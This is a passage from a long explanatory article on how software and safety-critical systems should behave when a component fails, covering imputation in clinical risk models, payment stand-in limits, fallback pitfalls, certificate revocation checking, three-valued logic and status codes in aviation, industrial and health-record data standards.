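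### A separate model for each gap

Instead of guessing the missing input, a hospital can switch to a model that never uses it. Substituting the expected blood pressure into the invented score gives roughly what such a model would look like:

score = −7.5 + 0.0905 × age + 0.745 × smoking

The weight on age has risen from 0.08 to 0.0905 because age now also accounts for blood pressure, which tends to rise with it. The score for the 60-year-old smoker is again 21.0%. In this simple case, using a separate model and estimating the missing input from the others give nearly the same result, so the choice depends mostly on which is easier to maintain.

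These separate models are called pattern submodels. *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (2025) gives their number as 2^P for P inputs, so three inputs need 8 models and ten need 1,024. Each model also needs enough patients with exactly its combination of available inputs. In *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (2026), the records contained 16 patterns of missing measurements, with between 1 and 243 patients in each, and one patient is too few to fit a useful model.

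A variant avoids much of this problem by training each submodel on every patient who has the inputs it needs. A submodel that doesn't use blood pressure can then also learn from patients whose blood pressure is on record. *Prediction with Missing Data* (2026) calls these complete case submodels.

The two kinds of submodel also estimate different quantities, which matters in an outage. Doctors often skip a kidney test because the patient looks healthy, so a submodel trained only on patients without a kidney result learns to associate a missing result with lower risk. If the kidney lookup then fails, the result goes missing for everyone, including patients with failing kidneys, and the submodel will tend to underestimate their risk. The missing indicator method, which adds an input that records whether a value is present, has the same weakness.

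A value missing because nobody ordered the test and a value missing because a server crashed should carry different codes, since the model can't distinguish them if both arrive as an empty field. In the first case, the hospital can use a model that treats the missingness as a predictor. In the second, it should use a complete case submodel or estimate the value from the other inputs.

### How much accuracy the gaps cost

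*Missing data and prediction*, a paper on pattern submodels, warns that getting an influential input wrong can make predictions much less accurate. Nijman and colleagues measured this effect for heart-risk prediction. For each of 12,616 patients in Utrecht, they fitted a model to the other patients' records, deleted some of the patient's known inputs, filled them in again and compared the prediction with what had happened to the patient.

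The main measure was the c-statistic, the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Inputs deleted | Average filled in | Estimate from the model's other inputs | Estimate that also uses extra patient data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.705 | 0.705 | 0.705 |
| Blood pressure and smoking | 0.691 | 0.691 | 0.698 |
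| Two cholesterol values, blood pressure drugs, smoking and diabetes | 0.680 | 0.680 | 0.696 |
| Age and sex | 0.606 | 0.622 | 0.693 |

Losing five inputs at once lowered the score by only 0.025 with the crudest method. This is weak reassurance, because those inputs had added little to the ranking. A model built from age and sex alone scored 0.679.

The result in the last row is probably too good, because the extra data included an estimate of kidney function from a standard formula that uses age and sex. A hospital that had really lost a patient's age couldn't have calculated that estimate. Nijman and colleagues call the scenario unrealistic and included it only as a check.

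The source of the averages and covariances also matters. When the researchers took them from a different group of Utrecht patients, the five-input score with extra data fell only from 0.696 to 0.684, but the predicted risks moved much further from the actual ones. This might not matter to a doctor ranking patients for an appointment, but it should concern a doctor comparing one patient's risk with a treatment threshold. A hospital that buys a risk calculator from elsewhere should probably re-estimate the averages and covariances from its own patients.

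Larger studies mostly agree that simple methods of filling in missing values do well unless a dominant input is missing. Berkelmans, Read and colleagues (2022), in *Population median imputation was noninferior to complex approaches for imputing missing values*, compared five methods on 419,533 people with diabetes in Sweden and checked them on 226,953 in Scotland. The c-statistic was about 0.82 in Sweden and 0.74 in Scotland with every method, and the methods differed only when they deleted age. An abstract posted by IVTEAM reports that simple and advanced methods also ranked patients about equally well for bloodstream infections from catheters, across 30,862 catheter episodes in Leuven.

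Some researchers still advise against replacing a missing input with the overall average. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* describes a model that ran automatically during anaesthesia to predict nausea after surgery. The anaesthetist couldn't ask an unconscious patient for missing information, so the team built imputation models to estimate it on the spot. The paper recommends this over both using an overall average and dropping the input.

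The c-statistic can't settle this dispute because it measures ranking over a whole population. In the invented example, filling in 130 instead of 145 lowers one man's estimated risk from 21.0% to 17.5%, below the referral threshold, but hardly changes his rank among thousands of patients. The better argument for estimating a missing value from the other inputs is that this can give a range that reflects the uncertainty. *Real-time imputation of missing predictor values improved the application of prediction models* (Nijman, Groenhof and colleagues, 2021), a second study, found that 95% intervals from two such methods contained the true value about 95% of the time. The methods were not always substantially more accurate than filling in the average when a single input was missing, and they helped most when several were missing.

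An uncertainty range can be accurate and still too wide to use. Clinicians in *The use of imputation in clinical decision support systems* (2024) were not very comfortable with risks based on imputed values and judged the intervals too wide for reliable decisions. They may have been right, because if the plausible values lead to different treatments, the doctor needs the actual measurement and better statistics can't replace it.

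### Doing less until the part returns

The fourth way limits what the system may do with an answer, rather than changing the answer as the first three do. Card payments are a familiar example. When a customer pays by card, the card network normally sends a request to the bank that issued the card, which checks the account and replies. If the bank can't be reached, networks such as Visa and Mastercard can approve or decline the payment on its behalf, under limits set beforehand, which is called stand-in processing. The network reports its decisions to the bank once the connection is back.

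The network usually doesn't have the customer's current balance or all of the bank's information about recent fraud. This hardly matters for a £4 coffee, but the bank's check is a safety component when the purchase is a £4,000 watch. A limit on the amount separates the two cases without anyone judging each purchase.

Suppose a bank has 50,000 cards in use during an outage, thieves hold one in a thousand of them, and the bank limits each card to £100 per purchase and £300 per day. The thieves can take at most 50 × £300, or £15,000, in a day. If they could instead spend up to a £5,000 credit limit on each card, they could take £250,000. The daily limit matters as much as the limit per purchase, since a thief blocked at £100 can buy again. These figures assume that thieves don't know about the outage. If they find out, they will use more stolen cards, so a bank might lower the limits as an outage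 goes on.

*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) proposes comparable limits for software that manages power, cooling and networks in data centres. If the software loses measurements from the equipment, it may continue with estimates that carry wider uncertainty, keep to conservative bounds, or hold. The design treats a digital twin, a simulation of the site, as a safety component: the software would normally test an action on the twin before carrying it out, and if the twin is down, it may take only safe actions chosen in advance. The paper is a tutorial and survey, so these rules are a proposed design and not a trial result.

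*Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to hand authority from the car to a person in steps. An onboard monitor checks that a zone around the vehicle is free of obstacles and that the system is meeting its safety requirements. If either check fails, a remote operator can take over some or all of the decisions. On a motorway, for instance, the operator might slow the car as it passes a stopped vehicle and then give full control back. The team tested the method in a laboratory and on a test track, using parcel delivery as the case study.

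The method assumes a fast, reliable network between the car and the operator, and a blackout like San Francisco's can cut that connection. A design like this also needs the car to be able to reach a safe stop on its own when it can't reach the operator.

### The case against fallbacks

Every method so far adds a second path through the system, and Jacob Gabrielson, an engineer at Amazon, argues that such paths often do more harm than good. In *Avoiding Fallback in Distributed Systems*, he defines a fallback as a different mechanism for getting the same result when the usual one fails. It runs only in an emergency, so its bugs can stay hidden for months or years. It is also hard to test, because engineers can't easily recreate the conditions that trigger it.

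His main example comes from Amazon's shop in about 2001. The website had begun to show delivery times, which it read from a supply chain database. The database couldn't handle that many requests, so engineers put a cache, a store of recent answers, on each web server. If the cache failed, the server would query the database directly. This worked until all the caches failed at around the same time. Every server then queried the database at once, and the load locked it up. The website went down, and because Amazon's warehouses used the same database, they stopped too. Without the fallback, customers would have seen product pages with no delivery times.

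Suppose a site receives 10,000 requests a second and its caches answer 99% of them, leaving 100 a second for the database. If the caches fail, the database receives all 10,000, a hundred times its normal load. An engineer who tests the fallback on one server when traffic is light won't see this overload.

Gabrielson's argument also implies that a fallback good enough to trust in an emergency may be good enough to use every day, in which case the system doesn't need the complicated main path. An emergency is a bad time to start using a fallback that isn't good enough for every day. He would rather engineers made the main path more reliable, returned an error that the calling program can handle, or kept both paths in constant use so that neither is a surprise.

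KinyaMed's history supports his view. An earlier version used a keyword matcher whenever no trained model was available. Bayizere reports that, on the project's test set, the matcher caught only a small minority of the critical cases and sent most to the routine queue with a confident message. He marks the exact rates as not reproducible because he never saved the script that produced them, and the test set consisted of generated messages. Even if the rates are inexact, this kind of error is worse than leaving the queue unsorted, because a nurse might have spotted a critical patient in an unsorted queue, but "nobody triages a patient the system has already triaged". Bayizere removed the matcher, and the program now returns an error that tells staff to sort patients by hand.

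Other fallbacks remain largely unproven. *JW-ASTClaw* (2026) describes solar telescope software that normally relies on a remote language model. If the network fails, the software is meant to use a smaller model on site, then fixed rules, and finally a human observer. The team hasn't yet measured how well the local model performs, because the station is waiting for the hardware. A weak connection could also make the system switch back and forth repeatedly, because three failed calls in a row move it down a level and a single successful call moves it back up.

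Saving money can also push designers towards rarely used paths. Weiss, Younessi and Steinhorst (2023), in *Reliability Analysis of Gracefully Degrading Automotive Systems*, simulated cars that keep critical programs running after a computer fails. The cars start dormant backups on other computers and shut down less important programs to make room. In one scenario this cut the overhead of redundancy by 80% compared with running a second copy all the time. The less important programs became less reliable, which the designers accepted. But a dormant backup does no work until the car needs it, so it lacks the recent record of working that a constantly running copy would have.

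The objection is strong against fallbacks that do the missing part's job in a different way, as the keyword matcher and the direct database queries did, but much weaker against leaving a part out. Producing a briefing without its guideline section runs less code than producing a full one and adds no load. Gabrielson's advice to return an error and let the caller handle it is close to leaving a part out. Stand-in payments fall in between because they use separate rules, but those rules are simple and the limits cap the damage if the rules are wrong.

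### Testing by removing parts

Designers can meet much of the objection by running the removal test described earlier on working software as well as on paper. They can switch off one component, send in cases with known right answers, and check whether the system holds, proceeds and stamps its output as planned.

Each component should be tested for at least four kinds of failure: no answer, a slow answer, an empty answer and an old answer. The hospital's three components therefore need at least 12 tests. Testers should monitor the working parts as well as the failed one. At Amazon, for example, the key measurement would have been the load on the database with all the caches off at once.

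The next step is to remove components in pairs. Total cholesterol and LDL cholesterol, for example, tend to rise and fall together, so a model can often estimate one from the other. Removing one at a time will make each seem to matter little, but a failed laboratory connection removes both.

The number of tests grows quickly. A system with *n* components has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and with four kinds of failure per component, each pair has 16 combinations to test.

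| Components | Single tests | Pairs | Pair tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 3 | 48 |
| 20 | 80 | 190 | 3,040 |

A computer can run 3,120 tests overnight, but 20 components can fail in more than a million combinations, even before counting the different ways each one can fail. It makes sense to start with components that share a power supply, database, network or supplier, because those are the most likely to fail together.

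Prediction models are easier to test because old records contain the right answers. The hospital can delete blood pressure from the records of past patients who had it measured, run the reduced model and compare the result with the full one, much as Nijman and colleagues did. It should compare how many patients cross a treatment threshold as well as the c-statistic, and repeat the test whenever the model changes.

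Tests before release don't give the reduced path regular use, so the hospital can also run it beside the full path on ordinary days and compare the results without showing them to doctors. Suppose the reduced path has a bug that affects one case in 200. If the path runs only in real outages, ten times a year, the bug has about a 5% chance of appearing in a year. If it also runs on 50 cases a day, the chance is about 83% within a week. The hospital could also send a few real briefings without an insight component, provided they carry the usual stamp. It shouldn't release real orders without the allergy check, so for safety components it should test live whether the hold works and tell the pharmacist in advance.

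A person who serves as the substitute also needs practice. *A-CPES* (2026), a proposed framework for AI agents in energy systems, requires a periodic "unplug-the-agent" drill at its two highest levels of autonomy. The operator withdraws the agent and measures whether the staff on duty can take over within the original time scale. Their skills fade when the agent runs for a long time without trouble, and the agent's performance figures don't show this.

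Some failures will get through all of this. A ten-minute test won't show what happens when cached data is four hours old, and a test system rarely carries as much load as production does during a serious incident. But when a fallback fails a test, the main path is still working, so the team can repair the fallback or, as Bayizere did, delete it.

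## Weighing the harm of acting against the harm of waiting

A patient with a mild chest infection can wait much longer for an antibiotic than a patient with sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within hours. The simple rule of holding every order that needs the missing allergy checker doesn't account for this difference. The hospital can roughly calculate how long to hold each order.

extra harm of acting = share of dangerous orders × share the check would have caught × harm of each

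harm of holding = cost of delay per hour × expected length of the outage in hours

Suppose 0.5% of orders are dangerous, the checker normally catches 80% of those, and each one that reaches a patient does 1,000 units of harm on average. Any unit works as long as both formulas use it. Releasing an order unchecked adds 0.005 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 4 units of expected harm. The other 20% of dangerous orders don't affect the choice because the checker would have missed them anyway.

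Dividing 4 by the hourly harm of delay gives the longest outage for which holding is better. If delay does 0.5 units of harm an hour to the patient with the mild infection, the hospital should hold her order for any outage under 8 hours. If it does 20 units an hour to the patient with sepsis, holding is better only for outages under 12 minutes. The checker is a safety component for both orders, so the hospital can't use that label alone to decide how long to hold each one.

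These figures are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. For the mild infection, the 8-hour limit falls to about an hour and a half if 0.1% of orders are dangerous, and rises to 32 hours if 2% are. A hospital could roughly estimate the share of dangerous orders by counting how often doctors cancel an order after a warning.

### What a pharmacist changes

Suppose a pharmacist can read the record and catch 60% of the dangerous orders. She misses an extra 20% of them compared with the checker, so releasing an order after her review adds 0.005 × 0.2 × 1,000, or 1 unit. If we ignore the time she takes, holding for the checker is now better only for outages under 2 hours for the mild infection and under 3 minutes for sepsis.

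Her check takes five minutes, which matters for the sicker patient. The table includes that delay.

| Choice | Expected harm, mild infection | Expected harm, sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Release at once, unchecked | 4 | 4 |
| Release after the pharmacist's check | 1.04 | 2.67 |
| Hold through a one-hour outage | 0.5 | 20 |
| Hold through a four-hour outage | 2 | 80 |

When a pharmacist is available to check orders, the hospital doesn't have to either release the sepsis order unchecked or hold it for an hour. A long hold is also harder to justify for the mild infection, because she could check that order too.

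The pharmacist's check prevents 3 units of expected harm, but a nine-minute wait does that much harm to the patient with sepsis. If she can't finish the check within nine minutes, releasing the order at once does less expected harm than waiting for her. For the patient with the mild infection, waiting does less expected harm as long as she can finish within six hours.

### What the formula leaves out

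The formula uses a single expected outage length, but nobody knows at the start how long an outage will last. Suppose 95% of the checker's outages last 20 minutes and 5% last three days. The average is just under four hours, so under the formula the hospital should hold the order for the mild infection, with an average harm of about 2 units. But after an hour the staff know the outage is a long one, and waiting for it to end will add about 35 units of harm. Holding the order for one hour and then releasing it unchecked reduces the average harm to about 0.4 units, and sending it to the pharmacist after the hour would reduce it further.

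Each hour of delay may also do more harm than the last as an infection gets worse. If the first hour does 0.5 units of harm, the second 1, the third 1.5 and so on, the total passes 4 units during the fourth hour, so the 8-hour limit is too long.

Irreversible harm needs separate treatment because the hospital can release a held order later but can't take back a dose. The formula also puts deaths and inconvenience on one scale, where 2,000 hours of mild delay equal one serious allergic reaction. A hospital that finds this trade unacceptable could hold every order that might kill a patient, even when the formula favors releasing it, but it would need an exception for patients whom the delay might kill.

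The formula also does not show who is harmed. In San Francisco, Waymo's passengers had chosen to ride in a robotaxi, but the patient whose ambulance waited 40 minutes behind a stopped one had no say. A company that counts only its own losses will leave out the harm to that patient. The figures should include harm to outsiders, and the people who set them should preferably include someone who could suffer that harm.

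Many cases can also fail together. If the hospital releases 200 unchecked orders an hour for eight hours, it should expect about six serious reactions that the checker would have prevented. The formula treats the 1,600 orders as separate small risks, but six reactions in one shift could fill the intensive care unit, and then the sixth patient would get worse care than the first. Holding all 1,600 orders has the same problem, because the backlog makes each order wait longer.

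### Fixed rules and judgment on the spot

A hospital can make the comparison in advance and set a rule, or leave the choice to whoever is on duty. One argument for fixed rules is that people can draw the wrong lesson from an outage. With the figures above, a doctor who releases 50 orders unchecked has about an 82% chance of seeing no harm that the checker would have prevented, and she may well conclude that the check is unnecessary. Meanwhile, each held order brings a phone call from ward staff waiting for the drug.

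Staff who write a rule in advance, with no ward waiting on the phone, can argue about the figures, test the rule in a drill and notice if it treats similar patients differently. An airline's minimum equipment list is also set in advance, so a dispatcher who badly wants a flight to leave can't change it to suit that flight. Software that makes thousands of decisions a second needs fixed rules anyway, because nobody has time to judge each one.

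The argument for judgment is that people who write rules can't foresee every case. The Cruise car that pulled over with a woman underneath was following a rule. Even in the simple hospital example, delay harms one patient 40 times as much as another, so a single rule for all antibiotics would be badly wrong for some patients. A doctor may also know things the software doesn't, such as that her patient took amoxicillin last month without trouble, which makes an allergic reaction much less likely than for an average patient.

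Fixed rules should probably set the default, with a named person allowed to depart from them for a reason specific to the case. That person could make an exception because the patient took this drug last month, but not because nothing has gone wrong all week, which is equally true for a patient who is about to be hurt. The hospital's rule might hold non-urgent orders for an hour before sending them to the pharmacist, send sepsis orders immediately, and page a senior doctor if she can't finish those within nine minutes. If doctors keep giving the same reason for an exception, the hospital should write it into the rule.

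### When danger rises with the outage

The figure of 0.5% dangerous orders came from ordinary days. The formula needs the share during an outage, which may be much higher.

The failure that stops the checker can also make dangerous orders more common. A database failure, for example, might also blank the allergy list on the doctor's screen, and more doctors would then order penicillin for allergic patients. If the share of dangerous orders tripled to 1.5%, releasing one unchecked order would add 12 units of harm instead of 4, and the limit on holding an order for the mild infection would rise from 8 hours to 24. Difficult cases can also cause the failure. An order for a patient on 30 medicines is more likely than most both to make the checker time out and to contain a dangerous interaction.

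The link is strongest when someone can switch the check off on purpose. Web browsers have had this problem for years.

### Web certificates and the unanswered check

When a browser opens a secure connection, the website presents a certificate, which ties a cryptographic key to the site's name. A certificate authority issues the certificate. A thief who copies the matching private key can impersonate the site until the certificate expires, so the authority can revoke it early. Browsers then need a way to learn about the revocation.

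The older way to check whether a certificate has been revoked is to ask the certificate authority during the connection, using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). Adam Langley, an engineer on Google's Chrome browser, explained the problem with this in *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), on his blog ImperialViolet. If no answer arrives, the browser can reject the certificate (hard-fail, or fail-closed) or accept it (soft-fail, or fail-open).

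Browsers chose soft-fail because checks often fail for innocent reasons. A hotel's Wi-Fi login page, for instance, may need a certificate while the network blocks everything else, including the OCSP server. But an attacker has to intercept the victim's traffic to use a stolen key, and can then usually block the check too. Langley's earlier ImperialViolet post, *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), compared soft-fail to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model* recounts how hackers who broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar in 2011 used a fraudulent Google certificate to intercept Gmail traffic in Iran. An attacker with that much control over a network could easily drop the OCSP requests as well.

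Suppose, using invented figures, that one connection in a million is an attack with a revoked certificate, that the attacker always blocks the revocation check, and that 1% of honest checks also go unanswered. Out of a million connections, about 10,000 honest ones and the one attack will get no answer, and soft-fail will accept them all, including the attack. Attacks are therefore about 100 times as common among unanswered checks as among connections in general, and they never appear among answered ones.

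Hard-fail would stop the attack but also block the 10,000 honest visits. By the hospital's method, that is worthwhile only if one attack does more harm than 10,000 blocked visits. This might be true for a bank but is unlikely for a recipe site.

Hard-fail also makes every site depend on its authority's OCSP servers. Langley warned that attackers could then take down many websites by flooding those servers, and that the authorities might not be able to afford the defence. GRC's *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?* argued for hard-fail, and its author reported never having had a problem after turning it on in Firefox. That is decent evidence that one careful user can use strict checking without trouble, but it doesn't answer Langley's objection, because attackers gain little from knocking out an OCSP server while almost everyone's browser ignores the failure.

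An incident in October 2016 suggests the harm this dependence could cause. Fastly's *GlobalSign TLS certificate revocation errors* describes how a technical error by the certificate authority GlobalSign led some browsers to treat several of its valid certificates as revoked, so some visitors couldn't reach sites that used them. GlobalSign removed the wrong answers, but visitors' computers could keep a copy for up to four days. Fastly, which delivers web content for other companies, saw no notable drop in traffic, and many browsers weren't checking OCSP. The damage would presumably have been greater if they had been.

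Soft-fail is still useful where the attacker can't easily block the check. Langley gives the example of a signed program that arrives by email. The sender may have a stolen signing key but no control over the recipient's network, so the check will usually get through. An unanswered check is then more likely to be an accident, so letting the program run is less risky.

### Moving the check away from the attack

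Browsers and certificate authorities now mostly look for revocation checks that don't need an answer during the connection, rather than trying to choose between soft-fail and hard-fail.

In 2012, Chrome announced a list of important revocations that Google sends to each browser in advance. An attacker can still block the updates but, as Langley pointed out, has to keep blocking them from the moment of revocation, whereas an OCSP check needs to be blocked only during the attack. But the list left out most revocations; according to Mozilla's *CRLite*, recent versions held about 35,000 of some four million, or roughly 1%.

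Mozilla, which makes Firefox, compressed the full set of revocations. Since Firefox 137, released in 2025, desktop users have had a local copy of all revocations in the public certificate logs. The copy is updated every 12 hours, and the downloads average 300 kB a day. Mozilla argues that a selected list is unsafe because about half of revocations have no stated reason, so nobody can reliably pick out the dangerous ones. It also announced that Firefox 142 would stop making OCSP checks for domain-validated certificates, which confirm only that the holder controls the site's name.

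Certificate authorities have been withdrawing OCSP too. The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers set common rules, made OCSP optional in *Ballot SC063v4* (2023) and required authorities to publish lists of revoked certificates instead. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that issues free certificates, switched off its OCSP servers on 6 August 2025. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives privacy as the main reason, because each request reveals to the authority which site a person is visiting. At their peak, the servers handled about 340 billion requests a month. DigiCert, however, was still running OCSP in 2026.

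The other approach is to let certificates expire sooner. Langley had suggested this in 2014, and Let's Encrypt made 160-hour certificates generally available in January 2026. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, calls revocation unreliable and presents short lifetimes as a way to depend on it less. A key stolen halfway through its certificate's life is usable for 45 days if the certificate lasts 90 days, but for only 80 hours if it lasts 160 hours. The thief can't extend this by blocking messages, because the browser needs only a clock to check expiry.

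| Method | What an attacker with a stolen key must do | What can go wrong without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| OCSP with soft-fail | Block the check during the attack | Pages load more slowly |
| OCSP with hard-fail | Replay an old "still valid" answer, which may work for days | Sites become unreachable when the OCSP server is down |
| List stored in the browser | Block updates from the moment of revocation | The list misses very recent revocations |
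| Short-lived certificate | Act within days | The site goes down if it can't renew in time |

Expiry is a strict check, so sites with short-lived certificates still depend on the certificate authority. But a site that renews with 80 hours left can survive an outage of more than three days, while a one-minute outage can turn visitors away under hard-fail. Renewing this often by hand is impractical, which is one reason Let's Encrypt keeps the short lifetime optional, and most of its certificates still last 90 days.

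The lifetimes of ordinary certificates are getting shorter as well. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum voted to cut the maximum from 398 days to 47 (Wilson, 2025, *Voting Period Begins*). The limit falls to 200 days on 15 March 2026, 100 days on 15 March 2027 and 47 days on 15 March 2029 (*SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era*, 2025). Let's Encrypt plans to limit its own certificates to 45 days by February 2028 (*Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*).

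Short lifetimes don't help much if the authority's own key is exposed, because an attacker can then issue new certificates at any time. This risk became real in October 2026 with eight certificates belonging to the authority eMudhra. Their private keys should have been enormous random numbers, but one was the number 4, and all were so weak that Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, could recover them.

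Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Ubuntu certificate revocation checks arrive in curl, OpenSSL is next* that Firefox and Chrome blocked all eight on the day a researcher found the problem. Most other software kept trusting them until operating systems shipped an update. Many programs outside browsers had never checked for revocation, so they had no failed check to respond to.

Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system, has begun to close this gap. In release 26.10, the download tool curl uses a local list built with Mozilla's method and refreshed every six hours. Pogorelec describes a test in which the previous release accepted a revoked certificate and the new one refused it. In release 27.04, Ubuntu's developers plan to extend the check to OpenSSL, a security library that more than 1,000 Ubuntu packages use directly.

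The new check still fails open until a machine has finished downloading its first list. During that time, curl connects without checking for revocation, so an attacker who controls the network from the start could block the download and keep the check off. Ubuntu says that developers using the version of the underlying software for Rust programs can set what happens when the data is missing. For a new payment server, refusing connections until the first list arrives would normally cause one short delay before the server has any customers.

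## Marking an output with what was unavailable

When the hospital decides to send a briefing without one of its components, someone has to write the stamp. A useful stamp has six parts, shown here for a briefing sent while the allergy and interaction checker was down.

| Part of the stamp | Entry for this briefing | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing component | Allergy and interaction checker | The doctor doesn't know what to look up |
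| Since when | Last passed a test at 15:35, no answer at 15:40 | Nobody can find the other briefings with the same gap |
| What the system used instead | Allergy list copied from the record, nothing for interactions | The doctor repeats work, or relies on work that nobody did |
| Conclusions affected | The interactions section | She distrusts the whole briefing or none of it |
| Uses ruled out | Starting a drug or changing a dose | She has to work out the consequences herself |
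| Expiry | 18:00 | The old briefing stays in use after a better one is available |

When the checker returned an empty list in the earlier example, the briefing carried a bad line:

> Interactions: none found.

A good stamp takes a few seconds longer to read:

> Drug interactions were NOT CHECKED. The checker last passed a test at 15:35 and did not respond at 15:40. The allergy list comes directly from the patient's record, but nobody has compared her medicines with each other. Do not start a drug or change a dose from this briefing. Do not use it after 18:00.

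The last successful test is a safer start for the period in doubt than the first failed one. The first failed test came at 15:40, but the checker may have stopped at 15:36. A briefing sent at 15:38 would then have the same gap but no stamp.

The briefing should expire at 18:00, but the stamp should stay on it. If the software just removes the warning at that time, an unchecked briefing will look like a checked one.

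### "Not checked" as a third value

In three-valued logic, a statement can be true, false or unknown. "Interactions clear" is true if the drug-interaction checker ran and found nothing, false if it found an interaction, and unknown if it didn't run. Many databases have only a yes-or-no field, such as `interaction_found`. When the checker fails, the program still has to fill in the field, and "no" is a common default. Nobody can then use the field to tell patients without interactions from patients who weren't checked, even after the checker is working again.

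Suppose the hospital releases a drug order only if this condition is true:

allergy clear AND interactions clear AND dose clear

An AND condition is false if any part is false, even if other parts are unknown. If no part is false but at least one is unknown, the condition is unknown. It is true only if every part is true.

| Allergy clear | Interactions clear | Dose clear | Whole condition | What the software does |
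|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | True | Releases the order |
| True | Unknown | True | Unknown | Holds it for the checker or the pharmacist |
| True | Unknown | False | False | Blocks it and asks for a new dose |
| False | Unknown | Unknown | False | Blocks it and asks for another drug |

If a condition has three parts, and each can be true, false or unknown, there are 27 combinations. The whole condition is true in one of them, unknown in seven and false in 19. Holding an order and blocking it need different responses. A held order may be fine once the check has run, but a patient with a known penicillin allergy gains nothing from waiting for the interaction result, so the doctor should hear about the allergy at once.

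Programs often mishandle the unknown value. In SQL, the standard language for querying databases, an empty field counts as unknown, and a search returns only rows that make its condition true. A search for orders where "interactions clear" is true leaves out the unchecked ones, as it should. But a search for orders where it is false also leaves them out, so a pharmacist who works from the list of problem orders will never see them. SQL also lets designers set a condition that every new row must meet. Unlike a search, which fails closed, this check fails open and accepts a row when the result is unknown.

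The logic can also be too cautious. Suppose a drug's dose limit is 500 mg for patients with weak kidneys and 1,000 mg for everyone else, and a doctor orders 250 mg while the kidney lookup is down. A rule written as "(kidneys weak AND dose at most 500) OR (kidneys not weak AND dose at most 1,000)" evaluates to unknown because each half contains an unknown, even though 250 mg is within both limits. The software can avoid this by testing the order against both possible kidney results. If the order passes both times, the dose check doesn't need the lookup.

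### Status bits on an aircraft

Engineers have built this third value into data formats for decades. ARINC 429 is a standard for sending data between electronic units on commercial aircraft. AIM's *ARINC 429 Specification Tutorial* (2019) describes each message as a 32-bit word, in which 19 bits usually hold the value and bits 30 and 31 can hold its status. Up to 20 units may listen on one pair of wires, and they don't acknowledge ordinary messages, so a sender couldn't tell which units had missed a separate warning. When the status is in the same word as the value, every unit that receives the value also receives its status.

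The two status bits have different meanings for different kinds of data:

| Bits 31 and 30 | Binary number | Decimal digits | On/off flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | Failure Warning | Plus, north, east, right, to or above | Verified data, normal operation |
| 01 | No Computed Data | No Computed Data | No Computed Data |
| 10 | Functional Test | Functional Test | Functional Test |
| 11 | Normal operation | Minus, south, west, left, from or below | Failure Warning |

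For binary numbers, Failure Warning means the source has a fault that could make its output unreliable. No Computed Data means the output is unreliable for a reason other than a fault. For instance, a radio altimeter may be working properly but be too high above the ground to measure its height. Mechanics need to know the difference because only a Failure Warning calls for a repair.

The code 00 marks a failure in a binary number and verified data in a set of on/off flags, and 11 means the reverse. A receiver that applies the wrong set of meanings will therefore take a failure for verified data. The bits are also 00 if a programmer forgets to set them. In a binary number, that mistake produces a false failure warning, which somebody will probably notice, but in on/off flags it marks the data as verified.

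The bits also depend on the sender detecting its own fault. ATSB's *In-flight upset*, the Australian investigation of Qantas flight 72, describes an Airbus A330 cruising at 37,000 feet in October 2008 when one of its three air data units began to send intermittent wrong values without flagging them as invalid. Two minutes later, the flight control computers responded to false angle-of-attack readings by pitching the aircraft down. The command lasted less than two seconds but was violent enough to throw unrestrained people around the cabin. The other two units worked normally. In faults like this, the receiver gets a wrong number with a normal status, so the system has to catch the error with a plausibility check or a comparison between the units.

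### Quality codes in a factory

OPC UA, a standard for exchanging data between industrial equipment and the software that monitors it, has room for far more detail. Each value comes with a 32-bit status code, and the top two bits give its severity: good, uncertain or bad. Under the rules in the OPC Foundation's *7.38.1 General*, software must check the status before using a value, take care with uncertain ones and never use bad ones. The rest of the code can give the reason. The OPC Foundation's *7.3 Data Access status codes* lists these among others:

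| Code | What it means |
|---|---|
| `Bad_SensorFailure` | The sensor behind the value has failed |
| `Uncertain_NoCommunicationLastUsable` | The source is out of contact, and this is its last good value |
| `Uncertain_SubstituteValue` | Someone overwrote the value by hand |
| `Uncertain_SubNormal` | The value combines several sources, and too few of them are good |
| `Good_LocalOverride` | Someone overrode the value, typically by disconnecting the input and typing in a number |

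Several of these name the substitute, which the aircraft format can't do. The last one is odd because it counts a number that someone typed in after disconnecting the sensor as good, so software that reads only the severity will treat that number as a measurement. The same software will miss a separate "partial" bit on historical data, because that bit is in the lower half of the code, which doesn't affect the severity. The bit marks a value calculated from an incomplete interval, such as an hourly average with 20 minutes of readings missing.

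The code for a last good value also doesn't show how old the value is, because its timestamp records when the server last checked the connection rather than when the value was last known to be true. An operator can therefore see a pressure reading with a timestamp from a minute ago and have no way of knowing that the reading is from yesterday.

The OPC Foundation's *7.11.5 StatusCode assigned to a value* requires a server to send an empty value when it has no known value, particularly when the status is bad. This is a very good rule, because a program that ignores the status then has no number to misuse. But the section also requires a server that doesn't support status information to report "good", which in three-valued logic amounts to turning unknown into true. This rule is risky because one old server in a factory can make every value that passes through it look sound.

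### Missing values in a health record

The previous examples mostly concern machines that send a number every few seconds. In a health record, however, a value can be absent for many ordinary reasons. HL7, the organisation behind the FHIR standard for exchanging health records, maintains a list of codes for these reasons. Its *SDOH Clinical Care* defines the first six codes in this table, and its *FHIR Release 3 (STU)* defines the other two.

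| Code | Why there is no value |
|---|---|
| `unknown` | A value should exist, but nobody knows it |
| `asked-unknown` | Someone asked, and the source didn't know |
| `temp-unknown` | The value may well become known later |
| `not-asked` | The workflow never led anyone to find out |
| `asked-declined` | Someone asked, and the source declined to answer |
| `masked` | Privacy or security rules hide the value |
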